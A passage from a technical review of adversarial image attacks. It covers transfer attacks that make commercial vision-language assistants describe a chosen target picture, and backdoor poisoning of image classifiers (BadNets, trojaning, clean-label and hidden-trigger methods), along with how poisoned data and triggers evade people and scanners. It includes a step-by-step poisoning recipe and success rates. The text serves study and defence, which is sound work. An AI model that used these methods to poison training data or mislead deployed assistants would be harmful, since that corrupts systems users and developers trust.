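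Targeted transfer is still harder, but it is no longer rare. One method, L2T, learns which image transformations to apply while it builds the noise. Its noise, built on ResNet-50 alone, produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16 and 41.5% for the transformer ViT, but only 0.2% for the adversarially trained network. OPS again did better on that network, with 45.2%.

Wang and colleagues also found that newer attacks aren't always better. Several that came after a 2021 method called variance tuning scored below its average of 52.7%, including one at 36.3%. They blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers test a new attack only against weak older ones. They advise saving attacked images as ordinary image files before testing them, because many researchers keep fractional pixel values that such files would round off.

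Attacks with equal ε limits can still differ in visibility, which also makes the comparison unfair. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) describes a benchmark of 23 transfer attacks with a limit of 16/255, in which many of the strong attacks appeared more visible than plain PGD. Some progress in transfer may therefore have come with more visible noise.

### Transfer to vision-language models

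M-Attack-V2, an attack on commercial assistants by Zhao and colleagues, uses four public versions of CLIP as surrogates. The attacker picks a source picture and a target picture and wants the assistant to describe the source as if it showed the target. The attack repeatedly crops the source and changes its pixels so that CLIP's numerical description of the crop moves closer to its description of the target.

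An earlier version, M-Attack, used one random crop per step. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive crops had almost nothing in common, even where the crops overlapped. Part of the reason is that these versions of CLIP are vision transformers, and moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every tile. They describe the gradient from one crop as

g = μ + ξ

where μ is the direction that all crops share and ξ is specific to that crop. Averaging the gradients from K crops keeps μ. If the crop-specific parts are unrelated, their typical size falls by a factor of √K, which is about 3.2 for the ten crops used in M-Attack-V2. The new version also adds momentum and compares the crops with a few other pictures similar to the target.

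The table compares four attacks on 100 pairs of pictures. Each attack had a perturbation limit of 16/255, or 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each answer matched the target picture closely enough to count as a success.

| Attack | Average change per value | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 11% | 12% | 17% |
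| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 28% | 19% | 31% |
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.038 | 60% | 61% | 97% |

This is further evidence that using more of the permitted change doesn't by itself explain transfer. SSA-CWA used about 94% of it and was the least successful of the four, while M-Attack-V2 used about 61%.

Using too little of the budget can still make an attack less successful. With steps of 0.25 levels, M-Attack succeeded on Gemini 3.8 Flash 46% of the time, compared with 87% with steps of one level. M-Attack-V2 reached 90% even with the smallest steps, because its gradients are more consistent from one step to the next and so cancel less.

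The exact percentages are uncertain. Success on GPT-6 Luna was 58%, 72% and 76% in different tests of M-Attack-V2 that appear to use the same settings. A larger test with 1,000 pairs is more reliable, and found success rates of 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% on GPT-6 Luna, 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% on Grok 4.7. An attack can also count as a success when the assistant describes only part of the target. In the test with 100 pairs, GPT-6 Astra's answers contained all of the target's keywords only 20% of the time.

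M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of images with GPT-4o and 100% with GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, although a different model judged those answers. At the high setting, the attack still fooled GPT-5 99% of the time. OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected something odd in a picture and zoomed in on it, but still described the target.

Success depends heavily on how large a change the attacker may make.

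| Limit | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13% | 20% | 20% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 44% | 51% | 69% | 98% |
| 16/255 | 68% | 64% | 94% | 100% |

With a limit of 4/255, the attack mostly fails on three of the four models. An attacker who needs a high success rate on the GPT-6 models therefore has to use noise that people sometimes notice. On Grok 4.7, a limit of 8/255 is already enough.

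Simple image clean-up gives little protection. When Zhao and colleagues compressed the attacked images as JPEGs, the attack still succeeded on GPT-4o 97% of the time. A light setting of DiffPure reduced this to 72%, and a strong one to 7%. But the strong setting comes close to generating a new image, so it may also remove details the user wanted to ask about.

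## Backdoor triggers, visible and hidden

Patches and faint noise exploit weaknesses in a model that its developer trained honestly. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness by tampering with the training, and so can choose the pattern that will exploit it. The simplest method is to poison the training data:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and a target label.
2. Copy some of the training images and stamp the trigger on the copies.
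3. Give the copies the target label.
4. Add them to the training set and train the model as usual.

Suppose a training set has many clean stop signs labelled "stop" and some stamped with a yellow square and labelled "speed limit". Only the square consistently separates the two groups, so the network can lower its loss on both by learning to respond to it. Images without the square still have their correct labels, so accuracy on clean images hardly changes.

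### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The user tests it on clean images and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough.

They began with handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. In one version, the trigger was meant to make the network add one to the digit, so that a 3 became a 4. The backdoored network got 0.48% of clean digits wrong, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger. The attack still worked when images with the trigger made up only 10% of the training data.

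They then attacked a detector for American road signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stamped stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

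The overall averages don't show all of the damage. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. A user might notice this by checking each class separately, but someone who has only the backdoored network doesn't know how accurate it would have been without the backdoor.

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The network labelled a photograph of the sign "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

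In another test, a network trained to give stamped signs a random wrong label classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square correctly. The honest network classified 82.0% of the same signs correctly, so most of the errors came from the training rather than the square itself.

A backdoor can also survive some retraining. The researchers replaced the last three layers of the backdoored American network and retrained them on clean Swedish signs. The trigger then reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% for a network built from a clean one. When the attacker made the neurons that respond to the trigger 20 times stronger before handing over the network, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

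The BadNets attacker controls the whole training process, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without that control. Their attacker knew neither the face-recognition model nor the rest of its training data. Adding about 50 poisoned images to roughly 600,000 clean ones was enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

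Research on backdoors and on adversarial patches began in parallel. *BadNets* appeared in August 2017, about four months before Brown and colleagues released *Adversarial Patch* on 27 December. At that year's NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Garg gave a talk on *BadNets* in the computer security workshop, and *Adversarial Patch* was a workshop paper.

### Building the trigger from a trained model

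Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who downloads a trained model, adds a backdoor and publishes the altered version. The attacker has no access to the original training data. BadNets starts with an arbitrary trigger and teaches the network to recognise it, but this attack starts by finding a pattern to which the network already responds strongly:

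1. **Choose a shape and a neuron.** The attacker picks the outline of the trigger, such as the Apple logo, and an internal neuron with strong connections to the layer before it.
2. **Optimise the trigger.** Gradient steps change only the pixels inside the outline, to make the neuron's output as large as possible. In one case, it rose from 0 to 107.
3. **Make substitute training images.** For each person the model can recognise, the attacker optimises an image until the model confidently gives that person's name. The images usually don't look like the person, but they can stand in for the missing data.
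4. **Retrain the later layers.** Each image appears once without the trigger and with its own label, and once with the trigger and the target label. This connects the chosen neuron to the target while preserving the model's other answers.

The attack made a face-recognition model give the target's name to 95.5% of stamped faces from the original data. Accuracy on unstamped faces fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. The whole process took about three and a half days for this model, nearly all of it spent on the substitute images. It took at most about seven hours for each of the other models.

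In one comparison, a trigger optimised for an internal neuron worked on all of the stamped faces, while one optimised for the target's output worked on only 18.7%. According to Liu and colleagues, the output trigger did worse because there are no layers after the output to retrain.

Making the trigger less visible reduced the attack's success. An opaque trigger covering 7% of the image worked on 98.8% of faces from the original data. Success fell to 86.8% when the trigger was 30% transparent, 59.2% at 50% and 36.2% at 70%. Shrinking the trigger to 4% of the image reduced success to 71.5%.

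### What is hidden, and from whom

Papers call a backdoor "stealthy" for different reasons. An attacker may want to hide the false labels, the trigger in the training images, or the trigger at test time, and different people could notice each one.

| What the attacker may hide | Who could notice it | When there is no need to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger in the training images | Someone who looks through the training set | The attacker trains the model and hands over only the result |
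| A false label | Someone who compares the training images with their labels | The same case, or nobody checks the labels |
| The trigger at test time | Someone who sees the model's inputs in use | The model runs without supervision |

A BadNets attacker who does the training can stamp the trigger on thousands of images and relabel them, because the user never sees them. Someone who slips images into another person's dataset has to expect that person to look at them. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" could then expose the attack even if the trigger is invisible.

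The inspectors also differ in what they can check against. Someone looking through newly collected photographs has no clean copies, so the poisoned ones only have to be non-suspicious. If the attacker alters pictures in a well-known public dataset, anyone with an older copy can find the changes by comparing the files. At test time, a guard may see a person wearing odd glasses but cannot know that the glasses are a trigger.

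### Common triggers and the distances they keep small

Triggers can take many forms besides a stamped square. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for similar weaknesses in models trained on clean data, and classified triggers by which measure of distance between the original and altered inputs each keeps small.

| Trigger | Change to the image | What stays small |
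|---|---|---|
| Stamped patch, as in BadNets | A pattern replaces a small region | Number of changed pixels (L0) |
| Blend | A cartoon or random pattern shows through the whole image | Largest pixel change (L∞) |
| Reflection | A second picture appears as if reflected in glass | Largest pixel change (L∞) |
| SIG | Brightness rises and falls in stripes, following a sine wave | Largest pixel change (L∞) |
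| WaNet | The picture bends slightly, as if printed on rubber | Straight-line length of the change (L2) |
| Invisible attack | A neural network hides a short text in noise that differs for each image | Straight-line length of the change (L2) |
| Style filter | Colours change as with an Instagram filter | L2 distance between image features, not pixels |

The stamped patch and the blend use the same formula as an adversarial patch, x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ. A stamp sets the mask m to 1 inside a small region, while a blend gives it a low value everywhere. If m is 0.2, blending a pixel value of 200 with a pattern value of 30 gives 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 30 = 166. A blend of this strength can change a pixel value by up to 51 on the 0–255 scale, whereas the stripes in the original SIG attack changed values by at most 20.

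Tao and colleagues use the distances in the table to approximate whether people would still recognise the original object. A trigger with a small distance therefore preserves the content but may still be easy to see. Some of the distances are arguably not small, since their L0 group includes a composite attack that replaces half of one photograph with half of another.

A nearly invisible warp can still put an image at a large L2 distance from the original, as a one-pixel shift does to a striped image, so an L2 limit would exclude such a warp.

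Filters change almost every pixel and can visibly turn a photograph grey, but people filter their own pictures so often that a viewer has little reason to suspect an attack. Cheng, Liu and colleagues considered solid-colour patches and ordinary filters too vulnerable, so in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* they developed a more complex version that gives pictures the look of sunrise.

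Automatic measures of similarity don't show which triggers are hidden. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports scores below 0.11 for both BadNets' stamped patches and WaNet's warps on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how much two images differ. A plainly visible patch can evidently get a low score because it leaves most of the picture unchanged. Triggers from another method, which generates a different pattern for each image, scored up to 0.59.

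### Poisoned images with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images have correct labels. The simplest method stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, such as birds labelled "bird", but the network is less likely to learn the trigger because it can already recognise these images by their wings and beaks.

In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much harder it is to plant a backdoor when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. They poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger. With false labels, the trigger worked on 88.1% of test images, but with correct labels it worked on only 2.6%. The simple clean-label attack became effective only when the attacker poisoned an extreme share of the target class, such as 70%. An earlier method, the label-consistent attack, makes the natural features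 harder to learn so that the network relies more on the trigger.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, went further and kept the trigger out of the training images altogether. Suppose the attacker wants a lighter with a small coloured square on it to receive the label "bee". The poisoned training image z should look like an ordinary bee t but produce nearly the same internal features as a lighter with the square, s̃:

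minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖₂² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

Here f gives the features from a late layer of the network, and ε is 16 levels out of 255. The developer sees bees labelled "bee". During training, the classifier learns to associate the features of these images with the label "bee". An image of a lighter with the square has similar features, so it gets the same label, although the square never appeared in the training set.

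To make the attack work on new pictures, Saha and colleagues kept choosing new source images and random trigger positions while optimising the poisoned images. They then retrained the last layer of AlexNet to distinguish two classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones from the target class. The trigger measured 30 × 30 pixels, less than 2% of the image. Across ten pairs of classes, accuracy on clean images was 98.2%, but on source images with the trigger it fell to 43.7%.

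BadNets reduced accuracy to 42.4% in the same test, using 100 stamped and falsely labelled images. Hiding the trigger and the false labels therefore barely weakened the attack here.

This result depends on features that change little during training. When the researchers built the poisoned images from an earlier layer's features and retrained only the last layer, accuracy on images with the trigger was 50.4%. Retraining three layers raised it to 64.6%. The attack was also less effective when the images came from many classes. With 20 classes, it caused 69.3% of images from one chosen class to be classified as the target, but only 30.7% when the images came from all the other classes.

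*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack doesn't work on networks trained from scratch, and presents a version that does, including on ImageNet. The attacker chooses which images to poison and changes them so that they push the network's parameters in the same direction as openly stamped, mislabelled images would. The attacker also retrains the surrogate model while making the poisoned images.

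### A faint pattern in training, a stronger one in use

In *Narcissus*, Zeng and colleagues also keep the correct labels, but they optimise the trigger so that it already points towards the target class. They train a surrogate model on related public images and some examples of the target class, then look for one pattern δ that makes the surrogate more confident about all the examples:

minimise Σ L(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

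The sum covers the target-class examples x, and t is their label. Such a pattern works like an extra, very strong feature of a bird. The network can learn it alongside the natural features, so the attacker needs few poisoned images.

During training, the pattern may change each pixel value by at most 16/255. At test time, the attacker multiplies the pattern by three, which raises the limit to 48/255. The table compares several clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, all with 25 poisoned images. The first two use the simple approach of adding the trigger only to target-class images.

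| Attack | Largest change in training | Largest change at test time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets trigger | 255/255 | 255/255 | 2.6% |
| Blend trigger | 51/255 | 51/255 | 1.4% |
| Label-consistent | 16/255 | 255/255 | 3.2% |
| Saha and colleagues | 16/255 | 255/255 | 4.9% |
| Sleeper Agent | 16/255 | 255/255 | 6.0% |
| Narcissus | 16/255 | 48/255 | 97.4% |

The test puts the older methods at a disadvantage because they were designed for larger shares of poisoned images. The rows for Saha and colleagues and *Sleeper Agent* also count only images from one source class. But the table shows that a limit of 16/255 often applies to only one of an attack's two stages. Four of these six methods use a fainter change in training than at test time, and three of them use an ordinary visible patch at test time.

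Zeng and colleagues justify the stronger pattern by arguing that people review test images less than training images, because test images often arrive online and the system has to answer immediately. The argument is reasonable for a car's camera but not for a checkpoint with a guard. People can often see noise limited to 16/255, so they would probably notice a pattern three times as strong more often.

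Saha and colleagues had a different reason for hiding the attack only during training. They considered a visible sticker more practical at test time than faint changes to many pixels.

The success of *Narcissus* also varies with the data. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, poisoning 0.3% of the training set. Its success rate was 98.9% on CIFAR-10 but only 33.1% on the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 13.6% on Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs.

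### What people can spot

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a strict test of whether people can spot poisoned training images. Twenty participants first learned what triggers typically look like, then had to pick the poisoned image from groups of five. Each dataset supplied 200 groups. On average, participants did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

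The forced choice makes this a stricter test than the one for *IAP*, where participants could answer that both images were clean. But the test used training images, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a trigger that the attacker strengthened when using it.

Other evidence on visibility relies on calculations. *IU* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack with faint noise, measures the change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio:

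PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

where r is the root-mean-square change per pixel value. An older attack has a ratio of about 19, or a typical change of 28 levels. The new one ranges from 26 to 34, or about 13 down to 5 levels. The attack succeeds less often as the ratio rises, though it still does well at 28.

The paper calls the new triggers imperceptible, but a ratio of 28 means a typical change of about 10 levels out of 255. Noise with a limit of 8/255 changes each value by at most 8 levels, and viewers often spotted even that. Like a norm, the ratio also ignores how the changes are arranged in the image.

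An attacker can also hide a trigger by choosing which images to poison. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), a blended Hello Kitty trigger is easy to see on a white background but much harder to see on a busy one, so the attack selects busy images. This helps hide the trigger in the training set, but at test time the attacker may have to use whatever scene is in front of the camera.

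Faint triggers can also be less reliable when the attacker controls few training images. The table shows success rates from tests in which Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the training images. BppAttack hides its trigger by reducing the number of colour levels in the image.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (stamped patch) | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
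| Blend | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| WaNet (warping) | 91.7% | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack (fewer colours) | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

The visible patch did best on all three datasets. WaNet often came close, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 87.7% to 79.1% on Imagenette. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect could take the drop as a warning, even if the warping itself went unnoticed.

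### What software can find

Software may still detect a trigger that people can't see. The 2020 review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* points out that invisible triggers resemble added noise, so defences that remove noise may also remove them. Attackers also have fewer triggers to choose from, because an invisible trigger can't be an arbitrary object.

The ordinary trigger in *Narcissus* contains many abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so a simple filter for such changes identifies it. Zeng and colleagues responded by restricting the trigger to smoother patterns, and the filter no longer worked well. Four other defences, including Neural Cleanse, also failed to stop the attack reliably.

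Some defences use images' internal features to detect poisoned ones. Saha and colleagues tried one called spectral signatures, which removes images whose features stand out from the rest of their class. They even specified which class contained the poison. The defence removed 135 images for each pair of classes. In eight of the ten pairs, it removed none of the 100 poisoned images, and in the other two it removed 55 and 8.

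A defender can also examine the finished model without seeing any poisoned images. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes trigger inversion, which uses gradients to reconstruct a pattern that makes the model misbehave. This search may still find a trigger that was kept out of the training set, because the model has to respond to it. But Tao and colleagues note that existing scanners can hardly handle triggers whose pattern and position change from image to image. To find such a trigger, a scanner would have to reconstruct the rule that produces the patterns.

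Tajalli and colleagues compared ten backdoor attacks to see where they leave traces. They measured how much the trigger changes the image, how clearly the network's features separate images with the trigger from clean ones, and whether a few internal channels carry the backdoor.

| Type of attack | Trace in the image | Trace in the features | Trace in the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or blend | Low to mixed | High | High |
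| Imperceptible (WaNet, BppAttack) | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Designed to hide in the features | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or the model | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

Every type of attack left a sizeable trace somewhere. The triggers that change the image least can still stand out inside the model. Clean-label attacks, which deceive someone checking labels, change the image most. Tajalli and colleagues found that defences can exploit some of these traces, but that an attack that gets past a particular defence may still leave traces.

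A backdoor can also leave little for a defender to find because it barely works. For example, Adap-Patch, an attack designed to hide in the features, succeeded on only 0.26% of Tiny-ImageNet images when the attacker poisoned 0.3% of the training set.

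## How adversarial patches and backdoor triggers differ and overlap

A stamped backdoor trigger, as already mentioned, follows the same formula as an adversarial patch:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The mask m marks the region and δ holds the new pixels. The two attacks differ in what the attacker optimises. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, y for the true label and t for the label the attacker wants. A patch attacker takes the parameters as they are and looks for a pattern:

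patch: choose δ to minimise the average of L(f(x′; θ), t)

A backdoor attacker picks the pattern and lets the training find parameters that respond to it, while keeping the model accurate on clean images:

backdoor: choose θ to minimise the average of L(f(x; θ), y) + L(f(x′; θ), t)

Most of the practical differences between the two attacks follow from what each attacker optimises.

### What each attacker needs and gets

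In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) compared the two attacks and noted that papers on backdoors rarely mention the connection. In their view, a stamped trigger has the same effect as an adversarial patch, but under a "strictly inferior threat model". A backdoor attacker has to change the model, while a patch attacker only has to observe it.

A backdoor doesn't seem to require strictly more access than a patch, because some attackers can influence a model's training without ever seeing the model. Chen and colleagues planted their face-recognition backdoor that way. Without access to the model, a patch attacker has to make the patch on other models and rely on it transferring. Pintor and colleagues' ready-made patches rarely produced the chosen label on unseen networks. An attacker who can slip photographs into a training set but can't obtain a similar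 model may find the backdoor easier.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own attack is another example. Their attacker alters shared software that computes the loss during training, and never sees the training data or the finished model. The altered code stamps a trigger on some of the images, gives them the target label, and combines two losses:

loss = α₀ · (loss on the normal task) + α₁ · (loss on the backdoor task)

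The attacker can't tune the weights α₀ and α₁ in advance, so the code computes them during training. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and minimize the length of the combined gradient, which stops either task from dominating.

They used this to make a ResNet-18 network label ImageNet pictures "hen". A nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel, and a toy that the code imitated with coloured rectangles each worked as a trigger 99% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 69.1% before the attack and at least 68.7% after it. One pixel is 0.002% of a 224 × 224 image. The one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 described earlier had to find a new pixel for every picture, but this backdoor attack reuses the same trigger.

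*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* calls a universal patch a "ghost" backdoor because it has an effect similar to a backdoor's on a model that nobody has tampered with. According to the review, an attacker can choose any backdoor trigger, while the form of a universal patch depends on the model. Triggers also usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular label.

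| | Adversarial patch | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | When the model is in use | During training or before release, and usually again in use |
| Access needed | The model's parameters, or a similar enough surrogate | Some training data, the training code or the model |
| Who chooses the pattern | Mostly the optimisation | The attacker |
| Smallest reusable pattern on ImageNet | About 1% of the image in a favourable case | One pixel |
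| Reliability | Depends on the model, label, position and size | Often above 90% once the model has learned the trigger |

The last row depends on the model having learned the trigger, which is much harder when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. The review also argues that triggers are more robust to changes in viewpoint and lighting, because the attacker can pick the most convenient object.

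Backdoors can also do more than force one wrong label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to read two-digit numbers, with one trigger that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them. It read "73" as 73 without a trigger, as 10 with the first trigger, and as 21 with the second. It got about 95% of the triggered answers right. In another test, a single pixel switched a network from counting faces to identifying four particular people, with 62% accuracy.

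Some backdoors don't require the attacker to change the input. Researchers made a text classifier rate film reviews as positive whenever the reviews mentioned the director Ed Wood, and this worked 98% of the time. Anyone who wrote such a review would set off the backdoor without knowing it. In photographs, a rare car colour could be the trigger. An adversarial patch can't work this way, because somebody has to put the patch in the scene.

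### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao and colleagues took the "ghost" idea further. They compare backdoors to security holes in ordinary software, which attackers can exploit whether a programmer left them by accident or on purpose. They therefore define a backdoor without regard to how the weakness arose.

Let g be a trigger, meaning any fixed rule for changing an image, and let p(x) be the label a person would give to image x. A model f has a backdoor vulnerability if someone can find a g that meets three conditions:

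E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ η

E[L(f(g(x)), t)] ≤ τ

E[L(p(g(x)), p(x))] ≤ γ

E is the average over images, and η, τ and γ are small limits. The first condition requires the model to be accurate on clean images. The second requires the trigger to produce the target label. Because this condition averages over many images with the same g, one trigger has to work on most of them. Under the third, which Tao and colleagues call human perception stability, people may notice the trigger but must still give the image the same label.

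Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker fits this definition. VGG16 was accurate on ordinary photographs, one sticker worked in many scenes, and a person would still see a banana on a table. So VGG16 had a backdoor vulnerability in this sense, although nobody had poisoned its training data.

Nobody can compute p, so in practice Tao and colleagues replace the third condition with a limit β on a distance Φ suited to the type of trigger, such as the number of changed pixels for a stamped patch. They then search for a trigger as follows:

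1. **Choose a template.** For local changes, they use the mask formula, but allow m and δ to depend on the image, so the trigger can move or change its pattern. For filters and other changes to the whole image, one network turns the image into features, a single adjustable layer alters them, and another network turns them back into an image.
2. **Collect clean images.** They used 100 for most searches on CIFAR-10 models and 300 on ImageNet models.
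3. **Optimise the template.** Gradient steps minimise L(f(g(x)), t) + λ · k · (Φ/β)ᵇ, where λ and k are weights and b is greater than 1.
4. **Check the result.** The trigger counts only if it is no larger than a planted trigger of the same kind. They then measure its success on all the test images.

The power b keeps the trigger within the limit. If b were 10, the fraction (Φ/β)ᵇ would be about 0.001 at half the limit, 1 at the limit and 58 at one and a half times the limit. The search would therefore face almost no penalty for small changes but a heavy one for large changes.

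Tao and colleagues first tested the method on models with planted backdoors, where it mostly recovered patterns resembling the real triggers. They then applied it to 56 normally trained models from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and 2 models that analyse software. They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65, all of them patch-type.

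In their most striking example, a trigger covering 0.9% of the image (roughly 22 × 22 pixels) made VGG16 give the target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A planted trigger they show for comparison covers 4.6%. The reusable *LaVAN* patches covered more than twice as much of the image as the 0.9% trigger and worked less often, though on a different network. But the 0.9% trigger is a selected example, and the simple patch triggers stay in one position, which is easier than working anywhere in the picture.

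The table shows average success rates on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each model, Tao and colleagues tried five or six target labels and took the best result, so the averages show what an attacker could achieve by choosing freely among those labels.

| Natural counterpart of | Average success |
|---|---|
| Composite (half of another picture) | 99.95% |
| Invisible noise | 95.5% |
| Stamped patch | 88.3% |
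| Blend | 86.4% |
| Style filter | 68.0% |
| WaNet (warping) | 31.5% |

The composite result is the least surprising, since half of the picture then shows something else, and a person might change the label too. WaNet is the clearest exception. The researchers conclude that ordinary models have no natural backdoors of this type, because such warps don't occur in the real world. A planted backdoor can therefore use triggers that a clean model hardly responds to.

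They trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. Triggers they optimised on three networks also worked on five others trained on the same pictures, in most cases more than 70% of the time. The networks probably learned the same superficial features from those pictures.

### Are these just universal patches under another name?

Tao and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from universal adversarial attacks, which a sceptic could say they had only rediscovered and renamed. They argue that a universal adversarial perturbation has no particular target label, stays within an L∞ limit so that people can't see it, and changes only pixel values, so the category can't include patches, warps or combined pictures.

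This reply holds for the faint universal noise of 2016, but not for the adversarial patch of 2017. Brown and colleagues' patch has a target label, works on many images and is not designed to be invisible. Tao and colleagues' patch search uses the same formula and nearly the same loss, with an added penalty on size. The objection is therefore right about patches, and "natural patch backdoor" is another name for a small universal adversarial patch.

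The wider definition is still useful because it applies one test to filters, reflections and patterns that change with each image. A sceptic could call those universal adversarial attacks too, with a different limit on the change. Whether planted and natural triggers behave alike matters more than the name, and the same study gives evidence that they differ.

A defence called STRIP blends each incoming image with many clean ones and checks whether the label stays the same, as it usually does when a planted trigger is present. Against natural universal patches, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of attacked images for only 3 of 20 models. Pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, hardly helped either. Both defences rely on the backdoor being separate from what the model normally does, but these patches use features the model also uses for ordinary images.

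Retraining on images with freshly optimised patches worked better. This is adversarial training with patches instead of faint noise. On one CIFAR-10 model, it cut the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95.0% to 26.9% and reduced clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. Composite triggers still succeeded every time after the retraining.

The two kinds of trigger can be equally useful to an attacker, but a developer has to deal with them differently. A planted trigger is also evidence that somebody tampered with the model, which may matter to a company deciding whether to trust its supplier.

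### Adversarial patterns as poisoning triggers

An attacker can also combine the methods by optimising a patch on a clean model, then using it as the trigger in poisoned training data. The model already responds to the pattern to some extent, so the poisoning only has to strengthen that response. Liu and colleagues used a similar idea in their trojaning attack, where they optimised a trigger to activate an internal neuron.

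In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) show how much optimising the trigger can help when the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. They put a 20 × 20 pixel trigger in the corner of each frame and poisoned 30% of the videos in one class, or about 0.3% of the whole training set. A fixed, unoptimised trigger never worked, and a random one worked 2.2% of the time. An optimised universal patch worked 61.1% of the time, and 82.2% when they also added faint noise that made the videos' own content harder to learn from.

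The attack's success rate stayed above 60% when the researchers poisoned 20% to 70% of the target class's videos, but fell to almost zero when they poisoned all of them. They suspect that the patch imitates the natural features of the class, so the model needs some clean videos to keep learning those features. A planted square unrelated to the class wouldn't have this problem.

In *Silent Killer*, Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) made a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1% of the images, kept the correct labels, and made the poisoned images the same way for both kinds of trigger, so that only the 8 × 8 patch differed.

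| Network | Arbitrary coloured patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.4% | 95.9% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 15.0% | 41.7% |
| VGG11 | 25.3% | 97.4% |

The optimised patch succeeded 45.76 percentage points more often on average. The result was weaker on MobileNet-V2, a network for which the optimisation also had trouble finding a good universal patch. Lederer and colleagues report that success at the two stages is closely related, so part of the backdoor's strength seems to come from a weakness the network had before the poisoning.

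The drawback of optimising a trigger is that the attacker needs a surrogate model trained on similar data, which an arbitrary square doesn't require. In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that universal adversarial triggers did relatively well even with few poisoned images, and attributed this to a surrogate trained on the victim's entire training set. Because a real attacker often won't have that data, the researchers used the public model CLIP instead.

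### Finding a trigger by making patches

Defenders use patches too. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, tries to reconstruct a trigger from a finished model and a set of clean images. For each class t, it looks for the smallest patch that changes other images to that class:

minimise L(f(x′), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that minimizing ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask's values, is a search for the smallest adversarial patch. The unstated assumption is that a clean model needs a large patch for every class, while in a model with a planted trigger an unusually small patch is enough for one class.

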